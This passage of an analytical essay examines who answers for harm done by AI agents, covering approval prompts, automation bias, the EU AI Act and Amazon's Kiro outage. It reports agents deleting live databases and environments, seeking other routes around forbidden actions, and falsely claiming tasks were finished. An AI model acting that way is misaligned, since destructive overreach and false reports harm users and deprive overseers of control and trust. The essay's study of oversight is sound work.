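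This is a good reply to anyone who thinks every disaster must have a culprit, but it helps the clinics less. They have trouble finding out which case they are in, because the facts are spread among five people, each with a reason to blame the others. A named person could help the clinics even if that person was not at fault.

*Find the Gap* agrees with Tigard that people hold one another responsible all the time despite gaps in what they knew and controlled, but objects that he does not clearly explain what justifies the practice. Drawing on the philosophers Manuel Vargas and Victoria McGeer, it answers that treating people as responsible helps to make them responsible. On this view, the company could name an administrator who does not yet read lists of permissions carefully, because naming her may lead her to do so. The idea is attractive, but it would be hard on her if the agent failed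 in the first week, before she had become more careful.

In 2022, Kiener assumed for the sake of argument that there was a responsibility gap. In *AI and Responsibility*, he argues instead that AI creates an abundance of responsibility. That fits the clinics' case rather well. If several people at the company already owe an explanation, a named person becomes the main one to give it rather than filling a gap. Kiener had allowed for this in his 2022 paper, where he suggested that taking responsibility might transfer it from a confused group to one primary holder.

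### Hired scapegoats

A company could also use a transfer like this to protect its managers. If agents saved the booking company 500,000 a year, it could pay a junior employee an extra 50,000 to be the named person, dismiss him after a disaster, and hire another. The threat of punishment would do no good, because it would fall on the employee, who could not change what the agent was allowed to do, rather than on the managers, who could.

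Champagne and Tonkens consider the cynical objection that a new candidate will sign after each punishment. They answer that people learn from the past, so fewer would sign after repeated disasters, and that the alternative may be robots for which nobody is responsible. Their answer is more convincing for presidents than for companies. The public watches a president closely, but few people outside the booking company would notice that it had appointed its third head of automation. They require the volunteer to have high standing, which rules out the junior employee but not a well-paid executive who knew nothing about the agent.

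A better safeguard is to require that the named person understand the system. This requirement is part of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory of meaningful human control, which *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) applies to AI agents. The theory has two conditions. *Tracking* means that the system responds to the relevant people's reasons and would behave differently if those reasons were different. *Tracing* means that at least one person who helps to design or operate the system understands what it can do and is in a suitable position to bear moral responsibility for it.

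The hired junior and the ignorant executive both fail the tracing condition. The engineer at the booking company might fail it too, if he never saw what the credential allowed. But the condition requires only that a suitable person exist somewhere in the chain, so the company still has to name that person rather than a more convenient one.

### Oversight before the agent acts

Baum and colleagues think this person would have to do more than watch the agent and step in when something looks wrong. There is little point in having an agent if someone reviews every action, and a person who reviews only the overall pattern may notice a problem after the harm has happened. Most of the work therefore has to come before and after the agent runs.

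The proposal's example is the head of a research group whose agent handles dozens of messages and meeting requests an hour. She writes down beforehand what the agent is for, what it may do, which considerations matter and when it must stop and ask her. Afterwards, she reads the records and revises her instructions. Suppose the agent turns down a student's requests for supervision because they look like low-priority meetings. No single refusal seems wrong, but after a week the student has lost touch with his supervisor. She learns from the records that she never thought to list supervising students as a priority.

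The administrator could likewise state that the agent is there to keep the booking page running, that it must never delete a database less than a year old, and that it must ask for guidance when two databases have similar names. She could not rely on the agent's own account when checking its work. Baum and colleagues cite a live test by Shapira and colleagues in which agents reported finishing tasks that the state of the system showed they had not finished.

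In their view, the overseer fulfils a duty of her role by preparing in this way. She owes an explanation for any harm she had a duty to guard against, even if she did everything right. They call this strict moral answerability, a central idea in a book by Kiener (2025). The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can answer only for what they had an opportunity to avoid. Baum and colleagues reply that there are earlier opportunities. The administrator could not have caught the deletion as it happened, but she had weeks to set up a backup.

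Her explanation may well settle the matter. Like Duff's swerving driver, she is open to blame only if she can neither justify nor excuse what she did. She might excuse it, for example, by showing that nobody could reasonably have expected her to see a gap in her instructions. The patients are entitled to ask her for an explanation even if she cannot reconstruct why the agent acted as it did.

If the agent ignored sound instructions, its provider is also answerable. Baum and colleagues argue that one person's responsibility does not reduce anyone else's, so the administrator and the provider can each owe a full explanation of the same deletion. This addresses much of the worry about scapegoats, because naming one person need not excuse the others. However, a company would have to say so in its rules, because people looking for someone to blame tend to stop once they have found one.

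Baum and colleagues admit that written instructions and inspection records can turn into "oversight theatre", which satisfies a regulator but changes nothing. The overseer also needs time to read the records, and her employer may limit what she can put in the instructions. They say the company should wait before using a high-risk agent if it is impossible to oversee properly. They connect this to the EU AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems. But they discuss a single overseer, and do not work out what happens when several people share the job, as they do at most companies that run infrastructure.

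### A signature for every consequential action

A proposal called API Liability would legally require a named person to accept responsibility in advance. An API is an interface through which one program sends commands to another, and agents use APIs to change cloud servers and networks. *Infrastructure Management Agents* explains the proposal with an invented case. Alice runs infrastructure at a large company, where an agent can change the network without approval. The agent detects unusual traffic and rewrites the firewall rules, which control who can connect to the company's systems. It has misclassified something, so the change exposes customers' data and takes several services offline.

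Afterwards, Alice's team blames the agent, the vendor blames the customer's settings, and the security staff say they never authorised the change. Under API Liability, the company would have had to name a Responsible Individual, such as its director of infrastructure. Every command that altered live infrastructure, network access or security policy would have needed a signed authorisation tied to that person. *Infrastructure Management Agents* predicts that the director, knowing she was personally accountable, would have let the agent recommend such changes but not make them. A human would have approved each one, and the company would have kept records and a way to reverse it.

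Naming a person in advance would make it much easier to find out who authorised a change. It is less clear whether it would make the changes safer, because the case is fictional and the prediction assumes that accountability makes people careful. Accountability might also make the director hide mistakes, or sign whatever the agent sends her if there is too much to read. Waiting for her signature would delay the response when the unusual traffic is a real attack. In the scenario, the company designates the person, with no mention of whether she can decline.

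Some of these problems would shrink if the named person signed once, when she gave the agent its permissions, instead of signing for every command. She could sign for a credential that lets the agent block suspicious traffic for an hour but not open new paths into the network. She would then have time to consider her decision, and she would be accepting responsibility for something she controlled. However, she could not stop a foolish command that fell within those limits.

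### Placing the duty on a company

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 moves most of the responsibility for how a self-driving car drives from the person in the driver's seat to a company. The company must accept this responsibility before the government authorises the car to drive itself. The Act calls the company an authorised self-driving entity. While the self-driving feature is on, the person in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives. She must still take over if the car gives her a proper warning, and she remains responsible for matters such as insurance.

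Under the Act, the company commits an offence if it gives false safety information or withholds safety information, and in some circumstances people within the company can be prosecuted too. They would be prosecuted for misleading the authorities, which they can avoid, and not for a bad turn made by the software. A law on AI agents could similarly make an executive at the booking company answerable for whether the company had described the agent's permissions and test results truthfully, while the company itself paid for the deleted database.

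Such a law is easier to apply to road vehicles than to agents. A car has one self-driving system and a fairly clear job, and the government can inspect it before it goes on sale. The booking company assembled its agent from another firm's product, its own credentials and a request an engineer made that evening. Nobody could have authorised that combination in advance. The Act would probably not have protected the Uber driver, because the immunity covers authorised vehicles and hers was a prototype. Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but as of 2025 the government planned to bring the full scheme into force only in the second half of 2027.

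### Six conditions for fair naming

Whether it is fair to name someone depends on what that person knew and could do. None of these writers gives a complete list of the requirements, but their arguments, together with the accidents at Three Mile Island and in Tempe, suggest six. It is fair to make an individual answer for an agent if:

1. she knew what the agent could do, including the worst that its permissions allowed;
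2. she set the agent's scope;
3. she could refuse to be named without suffering for it;
4. she could stop the agent;
5. she had the time and skill to judge whether it was safe;
6. the harm was of a kind that she could reasonably have foreseen.

The third condition needs care because Kiener would let employers make answerability part of a job. Someone who applies for a post that openly includes it can turn the post down and be no worse off, but an employee whose manager tells her to sign or leave cannot. The fifth condition may become harder to meet as people rely more on agents. Osmani cites a trial by Anthropic in which engineers who had written code with AI scored 50 per cent on a quiz about it, against 67 per cent for those who had worked without AI. The sixth condition requires the named person to foresee only the kind of harm, not the particular event.

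A person who fails a condition through her own neglect, such as by not reading the list of permissions, is still answerable. If she meets all six conditions, it is fair to ask her for an explanation and to blame her if the explanation is bad, but meeting them does not make her guilty.

Suppose the booking company names Marta, who has looked after databases for nine years, and she agrees. She had turned down an earlier request to answer for a different agent, and her manager did not hold that against her. She spends three days testing the agent on a copy of the system, and in one trial it deletes a file it should have kept. She therefore gives it a credential that lets it restart servers and delete old copies of databases, but not touch the live ones. She can cancel the credential from her phone at any hour. Two months later, the agent deletes a copy the accountants still needed.

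Marta meets every condition. She meets the sixth because she had already seen the agent delete the wrong file. The accountants can fairly ask her what happened. She may have a good answer, for example that someone in the accounting department had labelled the copy obsolete. In that case nobody has a reason to punish her, though she should probably make the agent wait a week before it deletes anything.

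Owen joined the company a month ago to answer support calls. The previous named person has just left, so the manager puts Owen's name on the form and tells him he will not pass probation unless he signs by lunchtime. Another team chose the agent's credential, which lets the agent delete anything, and only that team can cancel it. Nobody has shown Owen the list of permissions, and he has never run a database. That night, the agent deletes the clinics' appointments.

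Owen meets only the sixth condition. He could have guessed that an agent with access to a company's files might delete the wrong ones, but he could not have done anything about it. He should tell the clinics truthfully what he knows, as any witness should. The team that issued the credential and the manager should answer the rest of their questions. Under Champagne and Tonkens's rule about forced signatures, the manager took on Owen's responsibility by making him sign.

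## The approval prompt and what an approver can check

Marta and Owen each signed once, before their agents started work. Many companies instead have a person approve each of an agent's actions before it happens. This seems to give people more control than signing once, but how much control they have depends on what the prompt shows them and whether they check it.

### What happens when an agent asks permission

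Suppose the booking company had set its agent to ask before changing anything. The engineer types his request about the slow page, and then:

1. The AI model examines the disk and writes a command, for example one that deletes the largest database.
2. The harness, which is the program that carries out the model's commands, compares the command with a list of rules. The rules tell it to run the command, refuse it or ask.
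3. If the rule is to ask, the harness pauses and shows the engineer the command, often with a short explanation written by the model.
4. The engineer refuses, allows the command once, or allows it and tells the harness not to ask about similar commands again.
5. If he allows it, the harness runs the command using the administrator's credential and passes the result to the model, which chooses its next step.

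A long job can repeat these steps hundreds of times.

The engineer sees the command but may not be able to tell what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In one, a user asked Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to replace one word in a file. The prompt showed a dense line of chained commands and an option to skip future prompts for that kind of edit. Short commands can hide even more. "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever is in setup.py, which the prompt does not display.

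The prompt also shows the engineer little about the state of the system. He needs to know whether the booking page is using that database and whether a recent backup exists. The agent may have checked and drawn the wrong conclusion, or never checked.

The approver also does not see later steps. A request to pause the nightly backup because it slows the disk looks harmless, and so does a request an hour later to delete an old copy. If that copy is actually the live appointments database, the two approvals together have deleted the appointments and stopped the backup that could have restored the latest ones.

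Finally, the prompt does not show everything the credential allows. The engineer may assume that the agent can access only one disk, when the same credential could delete databases on every server the company rents. This matters most if he clicks "don't ask again".

He could leave the prompt and check most of these things himself, but that might take five minutes, while clicking takes a second.

### What the click records

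After the deletion, the company's log would probably contain the time, the command, the engineer's account name and his approval. Someone reading it later could easily conclude that he knew the live database would be deleted, but he had agreed to delete what the agent had described as an old copy. The log may not include that description, and it will not show whether he had any practical way to check it.

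A click on the approval prompt is therefore good evidence that someone had the chance to refuse, but it does little to show that he knew what he was allowing. The engineer owes the clinics an explanation for his approval. Relying on the agent's description might be a fair excuse if he had no access to the database, but a weak one if he could have checked the description there.

The engineer's approval also meets few of the six conditions for fairly naming him as answerable. He could stop this command, but he did not set the agent's scope and may not have known the worst damage its credential allowed. Still, his name is the easiest to find, so an approval prompt can unintentionally create a moral crumple zone. According to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*, IBM has warned that relying on humans in the loop amounts to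 "liability laundering".

A better record would separate what the engineer wanted from what he permitted. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, recommends that permission systems make this distinction. The practitioners cared whether an action matched their request, whether they could undo it, and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened. At the booking company, the record would show that the engineer asked for a faster page and permitted a deletion, so a reader could at least ask who thought the faster page required the deletion.

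### How often people approve, and what they miss

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, accepted 93 per cent of approval prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), also from Anthropic, gives 97 per cent. But users rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent presented for whole tasks. They may find a plan easier to judge than a command, or have more opinions about plans.

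A high approval rate does not prove that reviewers are careless. If one request in a hundred is harmful, a perfect reviewer will approve the other 99. To find out whether reviewers are checking, someone has to plant a harmful request and see whether they reject it.

Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. They caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue made them worse, but most testers missed the command even early in a session.

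An automated check, in which a separate AI model reviews each command, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Anthropic published this comparison when it was making the automated check the default, so it had a commercial reason to present manual approval as weak. The testers were also not working on their own code, and an engineer who could delete his employer's records might check commands more carefully. Even so, manual approval would have to catch far more than 13.6 per cent to count as a safeguard.

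Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission prompts. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 reports, and the user's review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. Some reports involved both. People publish such reports when something goes wrong, so the numbers don't measure how often prompts work.

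Ordinary users did better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of email and travel. One group of 34 had to approve or refuse each of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The group refused 60 per cent of these overreaching actions.

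Two differences might explain why Yan's participants refused so much more often than Anthropic's testers. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including any recipient or amount of money. More than a third of the actions were also out of bounds, which gave participants reason to stay suspicious. But some of the out-of-bounds actions were hardly dangerous. Most people let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which they may well have wanted. About a third let it permanently delete an old work timesheet, which is closer to the clinics' case. Participants spent about eight seconds on each of the 18 requests.

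### Automation bias

Long before companies had AI agents, psychologists studied this kind of failure in cockpits. They call it automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of looking for information oneself. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, distinguishes two errors it can cause. In an omission error, people miss a problem because the aid did not point it out. In a commission error, they follow the aid without checking, or despite better information that contradicts it. An engineer who approves the deletion of a live database makes a commission error. If the agent had paused the backups without asking and he had not noticed, that would have been an omission error.

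Skitka's team had 80 students fly simulated flights, half of them with an aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid did not announce six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong recommendations, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although the researchers had told them that the aid could be wrong and the gauges were always right.

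These students underestimated the aid. They thought its recommendations were right about 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94 per cent. It seems that people can distrust an automated system and still do what it recommends. The students also performed better overall with the aid than without it, responding correctly to about 89 events instead of 84.

### Whether accountability makes people check

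A named approver should catch more errors than an anonymous one if people check more carefully when they expect to answer for the result. *Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) reports that participants held accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, showed less automation bias than the others.

A smaller experiment had a similar result. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students tried to identify targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more mistakes, but this difference disappeared among those who were accountable.

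Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found, however, that imposing accountability on professional pilots had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more, but this finding came from a later analysis of the results, and careful pilots may simply be more inclined to feel accountable. Perhaps an experimenter can add little to the responsibility that a pilot already feels. If so, putting an experienced administrator's name on a form may change her behaviour less than it would change a student's.

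Accountability also helps only if the approver has something to check. The students in Skitka's study had accurate gauges on the same screen as the aid, so a student who decided to be careful could find the answer by looking at them. An engineer who expects to answer for every click may carefully read the words "old copy" in an approval prompt and still not know which database is live.

Even people who look for evidence may check the wrong things. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing AI agents that wrote code. The participants ran tests and inspected the results, but they never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Some misread the evidence they had. Their success at finding defects varied considerably from task to task, but their confidence hardly changed, so they had little sense of when to look harder.

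Zhong and colleagues propose showing people the effects of commands instead. Their system, YoloFS, holds an agent's changes to files in a temporary area until the user accepts them. Both the user and the agent can see which files the agent has changed or deleted. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agent noticed and reversed the damage. In the other three, the user could still reject it. With a similar system for databases, the engineer might have seen that he was about to delete 40,000 appointments, the latest made two minutes earlier. But no system can hold back everything, and an agent's reading of a password, for instance, can't be undone.

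### Two hundred requests a shift

Repeated approval takes up an engineer's time and can still let harmful requests through. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests per shift, two of them harmful. An engineer who spends 20 seconds on each request will spend about 67 minutes per shift on approvals. Over 250 shifts, the agent makes 500 harmful requests. An engineer who catches 90 per cent of them lets 50 through, and one who catches half lets 250 through.

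He could instead review only the ten requests for actions nobody can undo, such as deleting a database that has no backup. Reviewing each for five minutes would take 50 minutes in total and give him enough time to look up which database the booking page is using.

| What the engineer reviews | Minutes per shift | Harmful requests allowed in 250 shifts |
|---|---|---|
| All 200, catching 90% | 67 | 50 |
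| All 200, catching 50% | 67 | 250 |
| All 200, catching 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did | 67 | 432 |
| Ten irreversible requests, catching 90%, with both harmful requests among them | 50 | 50 |
| Ten irreversible requests, catching 90%, with one of the two harmful requests outside them | 50 | 275 |

The last row shows how much depends on the 190 requests he no longer reads. If one harmful request per shift is among them, he lets through more harmful requests than the engineer who skims everything and catches half. The company can undo a reversible mistake, but only if someone notices it in time and the small changes do not add up to something permanent.

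Someone also has to sort the requests correctly. The agent should not do this alone, since an agent that mistakes the live database for a spare copy will also classify deleting it as doing no lasting harm. Such mistakes often cause permanent losses. In the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, the user could not fully recover the files in 40 per cent of the cases with a known outcome.

Yan's experiment suggests that people find it hard to sort requests in advance. In a second group, 35 people wrote a rule for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. They were therefore still prompted for most decisions, and they approved 67 per cent of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40 per cent in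 the group that was asked about every action.

It is unclear why writing rules was associated with more approvals. The two groups did not see the same prompts, and Yan recruited some of the second group later, without random assignment. But the "never" rules blocked all 31 overreaching actions they covered. An administrator setting up an agent can likewise write "ask me before deleting a live database", which may leave the decision to a tired colleague at night, or issue a credential that cannot delete one.

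### Brandwine's case against repeated approval

Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, argued against having people approve every action an agent takes in an interview with The Register. He thinks people overrate their own abilities and are "not terribly consistent" (Lyons, 2026, *Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance*). He also argues that people who have to approve an agent's actions repeatedly will do a good job at first, then an okay job, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job" (The Executive Brief, *Amazon Security's Eric Brandwine says humans in the loop fail*).

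Brandwine compares approval prompts to alarms in a hospital emergency room. New staff respond to every alarm, but most are false, so they stop responding, and eventually a patient comes to harm. He calls this the normalisation of deviance, in which a shortcut becomes normal because nothing bad has happened yet. He would reserve human approval for cases that need it.

Brandwine instead wants "accountability end to end". If his agent writes and runs a script that causes an outage, he is as responsible as if he had typed the commands. Each agent at Amazon has its own identity, so the logs distinguish what an agent did on a person's behalf from what that person did directly. Amazon also limits what agents may do. Brandwine points out that agents, unlike employees, don't fear losing their jobs or going to jail. He concludes that companies should restrict an agent's permissions rather than look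 for someone to punish.

An agent that lacks permission to do something may look for another way to do it. Brandwine gives the example of an agent that has to upgrade a database and becomes fixated on deleting it. He says Amazon gets much better results when it also tells the agent why an action is forbidden, for example because it would interrupt a live service, but he gives no figures.

Anthropic's experiment supports his view of repeated approval and, if anything, suggests the problem is worse, since its testers did a poor job from the start. Baum and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the engineer Thomas Sheridan's older theory of how people supervise machines. Sheridan divided the work into planning, instructing the machine, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the result. Monitoring is the hardest of these to keep up for long.

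Brandwine's alternative is less convincing as an account of who should answer. A log entry that names Eric shows whose agent it was, but not whether he could have limited it. If another team chose the agent's permissions, he is in much the same position as Owen. Hembree (2026), in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, also notes that Amazon sells services for running agents, and that human checkpoints slow its customers down. Amazon itself still uses human approval. After a series of outages, it began requiring a senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted code changes by junior and mid-level staff, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*.

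### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act relies on human oversight to make what it calls high-risk systems safer. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design must also help them remain aware of automation bias.

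Article 26 requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them in that role. An employer who chose Owen to oversee such a system would probably break this rule, because Owen had never run a database and could not cancel the agent's credential.

In an experiment on crews monitoring an automated system, Skitka and colleagues found that training people about automation bias reduced commission errors (following wrong automated advice) but not omission errors (missing problems the system didn't flag). This suggests that such training may make an engineer more likely to refuse a bad request, but no more likely to notice a change that the agent never mentioned.

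For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, Article 14 requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, except in some policing and border work. The crew experiment gives some reason to doubt this safeguard too, because two people were no better than one at catching the automation's mistakes. But those crews worked together, and two people who check separately may do better if neither assumes the other has been careful.

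Green (2022) objects to such rules more generally in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do the oversight the policies ask of them. As a result, he argues, the rules reassure the public about faulty systems and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm. Green would require agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works, and submit that evidence to public review, before they adopt an algorithm.

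A private company could apply the first half of this proposal quite cheaply. The booking company could mix a few fake deletion requests in with the real ones, as Anthropic did, and count how many its engineers refuse. If they refuse only one in seven, the company knows it should not rely on prompts to protect the clinics' records. The test would also show whether the engineer who approved a real deletion was unusually careless or did what nearly everyone in his position does.

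The Act's text requires effective human oversight but does not prescribe approval of each step. Baum and colleagues think that their kind of oversight, done mostly before and after the agent runs, could satisfy Article 14, though regulators may not agree.

The Act's list of high-risk uses covers infrastructure narrowly. It includes AI systems that serve as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component is meant to protect people, property or the infrastructure itself. The Act's examples include systems that monitor water pressure and systems that control fire alarms in cloud computing centres. An agent that frees disk space on a booking server would almost certainly not count, even though it can delete a week of medical appointments.

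The EU has also postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Those for the listed uses, including infrastructure, were due to apply from August 2026 but will now apply from 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws, such as lifts, the new date is 2 August 2028.

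## Amazon's Kiro outage and the finding of user error

In mid-December 2025, a tool called Cost Explorer stopped working in one Amazon Web Services (AWS) region in mainland China after engineers let an AI agent make changes to it. AWS is Amazon's cloud division, and its regions are groups of data centres. Cost Explorer shows AWS customers what they are spending. Amazon pointed to its approval prompts when it had to explain the interruption.

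### What the Financial Times reported and what Amazon confirmed

Most of the story comes from the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, published in February 2026. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the engineers had used Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. Kiro judged it best to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. An environment is the set of servers and settings that a service runs on. Rebuilding one can be a sensible way to fix a test copy, but it takes a live service offline until the rebuild is finished.

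In a public reply, Amazon confirmed that Cost Explorer had failed in one of its 39 regions. It said that no other service was affected and that no customer had asked about the interruption. It called the interruption brief without giving its length, and did not mention a deletion. The claims of a 13-hour interruption and a deletion therefore come only from unnamed sources, although Amazon did not specifically dispute either in its reply.

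Both sides may have had reasons to slant the story. Some of the employees who spoke to the newspaper doubted that AI tools were very useful for their work. Amazon sells Kiro to other companies and would not want them to think it deletes things.

Employees also described an earlier outage involving Amazon Q Developer, an AI chatbot that helps engineers write code. The Financial Times did not give the date of this outage or say which system failed. A senior AWS employee called the two outages "small but entirely foreseeable" and said that engineers had let the AI resolve a problem without intervening. Amazon told the newspaper that the Q Developer incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service" and that both incidents were user error. But in its public reply, Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be true if an internal system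 failed without affecting any service that AWS sells.

### Amazon's argument

Amazon summed up its position as "user error, not AI error". Put together from its various statements, the argument goes like this:

1. Kiro asks for authorisation before it takes any action, unless the user changes that setting.
2. The engineer had "broader permissions than expected" because of a misconfigured role, which is a set of permissions that a person or program can use.
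3. Anyone with that role could have caused the same interruption, using any developer tool or typing the commands by hand.
4. So the error lay in the access controls, and it was a coincidence that an AI tool was involved.

According to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*, an AWS spokesperson also stressed that users have to configure which actions Kiro can take. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it published no figures.

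The first two steps concern separate controls. A role determines whether a command will work, and the approval prompt determines whether a person sees the command first. Giving the engineer too many permissions would not normally turn off the prompt. If Kiro did delete the environment, someone had either approved the deletion or set Kiro not to ask for approval. Amazon has explained the role but has not said which of these happened.

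The third step is probably true, but it only shows that an engineer could have made the deletion by hand. How likely it was depends on whether a person or an agent was using the role. Suppose engineers use the role for 1,000 repairs a year. If an engineer working by hand would wrongly delete a live environment once in 10,000 repairs, the company can expect one such outage every ten years. If an agent would do so once in 500 repairs, the company can expect two a year. These rates are invented, but they show how the same misconfigured role could be a minor risk when a person uses it and a serious one when an agent does.

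"User error" also doesn't specify which user made the error. It suggests the engineer who was using Kiro, but an administrator may have misconfigured the role. Amazon's finding fits Brandwine's view that whoever runs an agent answers for what it does. The finding could also make the engineer a moral crumple zone, though Amazon did not name the engineer.

### Inherited permissions

According to employees who spoke to the Financial Times, Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave the tools that person's permissions. This saves having to set up new permissions for each agent. It also seems safe, since the agent can't do anything the engineer couldn't.

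People usually have more permissions than any one task requires. An engineer may be allowed to delete an environment because an emergency might require it once a year, and otherwise never consider doing so. An agent that inherits this permission has it during every repair, along with any permissions the engineer was given by mistake. The engineer's caution limits how the agent uses these permissions only if the engineer reads what the agent proposes.

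In November 2026, Matt Garman, the head of AWS, recommended narrower permissions, writing that an agent should have at most those of the employee it works for and that many jobs call for less, according to Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026). Red Hat's *When an AI agent acts on your behalf* (2026) describes a way to enforce this, in which an agent can do only what both it and its user have permission to do. If the engineer may read, restart and delete, and the agent may read, restart and create, then the agent can only read and restart for that engineer. A mistake in the engineer's role would then do no harm unless the agent's own permissions contained the same mistake.

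### A second person's approval

Employees told the Financial Times that AWS engineers normally needed another person's approval before making changes like these, but that the engineers in the two incidents did not. After the December interruption, Amazon introduced staff training and required peer review for access to production systems.

Adding a safeguard after an accident does not prove that leaving it out was careless. American courts generally refuse to treat later repairs as proof of negligence, partly because that would discourage repairs. Employees' statements that such changes normally got a second approval are stronger evidence against Amazon. If they are right, the company knew that one person should not make such changes alone, and still let one person make them with an agent.

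A second reviewer helps most when the two people check different things. Suppose the engineer and a colleague each miss half of all harmful changes. If their mistakes are independent, only a quarter get past both. But if both rely on the agent's description of what it is about to do, they will tend to miss the same ones, and close to half could still get through.

Amazon's phrase "peer review for production access" could mean that a colleague checks every change or that a colleague checks who gets access. The second kind of review would happen when someone gives the agent access, and a colleague who checked the engineer's role at that stage might have noticed that its permissions were too broad.

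Amazon's retail business had a similar dispute a few months later. *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, a Financial Times report from March 2026, attributed the rule that senior engineers must sign off AI-assisted changes to an internal briefing note. Amazon denies introducing any new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools.

Amazon said that only one of those retail outages involved AI, and again blamed user error. An engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an internal wiki someone had failed to update. Amazon acknowledged that its systems had let the engineer's error spread further than it should have. Fortune (2026) adds that an internal document originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that Amazon deleted the reference before the meeting, according to CNBC. Amazon may have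 been correcting a mistake or trying to protect the tools.

### Whom it would be fair to name

The six conditions for fair naming give different results for the engineer who used Kiro and for whoever set the permissions.

| Condition | Engineer who used Kiro | Whoever set the permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Knew the worst the agent could do | Unclear, because Amazon has not said who expected narrower permissions | Could have found out by reading the role |
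| Set the agent's scope | Perhaps chose when Kiro had to ask, but may not have chosen the role | Yes |
| Could refuse to answer for it | Unknown | Unknown |
| Could stop the agent | Probably, if watching it | Yes, by withdrawing the role, if someone raised the alarm in time |
| Had the time and skill to judge | Unknown | Probably had more time, since this work came before the repair |
| Could foresee this kind of harm | Yes | Yes |

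The first condition matters most for the engineer, but Amazon's wording leaves unclear whether the permissions were broader than the engineer expected or only broader than the company expected. If the engineer expected narrower permissions, the engineer did not know the worst that Kiro could do and may have had no reason to check. If only the company expected narrower permissions, the engineer may have known what Kiro could do and let it run anyway.

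Pressure from managers is relevant to the third condition. Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon wanted 80 per cent of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and closely tracked how many did. This would make it awkward to avoid the tools altogether, but a developer could meet the target by asking Kiro to write a test, without letting it change a live service unattended. The target is better evidence about the managers, who were encouraging people to use agents before they required a second approval.

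On the published facts, whoever set the permissions is the fairer person to hold answerable. That person controlled the agent's scope and could have found out the worst damage it allowed. If the engineer set them, the case against the engineer is much stronger. Two people may instead have been involved, an administrator who misconfigured one role and a manager who decided that agents should inherit their users' permissions. The administrator would answer for the broad role, and the manager for letting an agent use it without a second approval.

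The engineer still owes an explanation for handing the repair to Kiro. The harm was small, though, so an explanation might be enough.

### What is missing for a verdict

Amazon wrote an internal report on the interruption but never published it, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. The company says it reviews such incidents through a process called Correction of Error, regardless of their effect on customers. So the people involved may have fully explained their actions to colleagues, but outsiders cannot check whether "user error" is a fair summary.

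Who is to blame depends mostly on whether Kiro asked for approval before deleting the environment and who, if anyone, gave it. Kiro's log could show both. If the engineer approved a clear request to delete a live environment, much of the blame shifts to the engineer. If a team-wide setting had turned the prompts off, much of it shifts to whoever chose that setting.

Responsibility also depends on what the engineer told Kiro to do. "Rebuild this environment" would make the deletion the engineer's decision, whereas "fix this error" would leave the choice of method to the agent. It would also help to know who configured the role, when, and whether anyone had warned that it was too broad. Nobody has explained why the interruption lasted 13 hours. A missing backup or an untested recovery plan might have slowed the recovery, and that would be someone else's responsibility.

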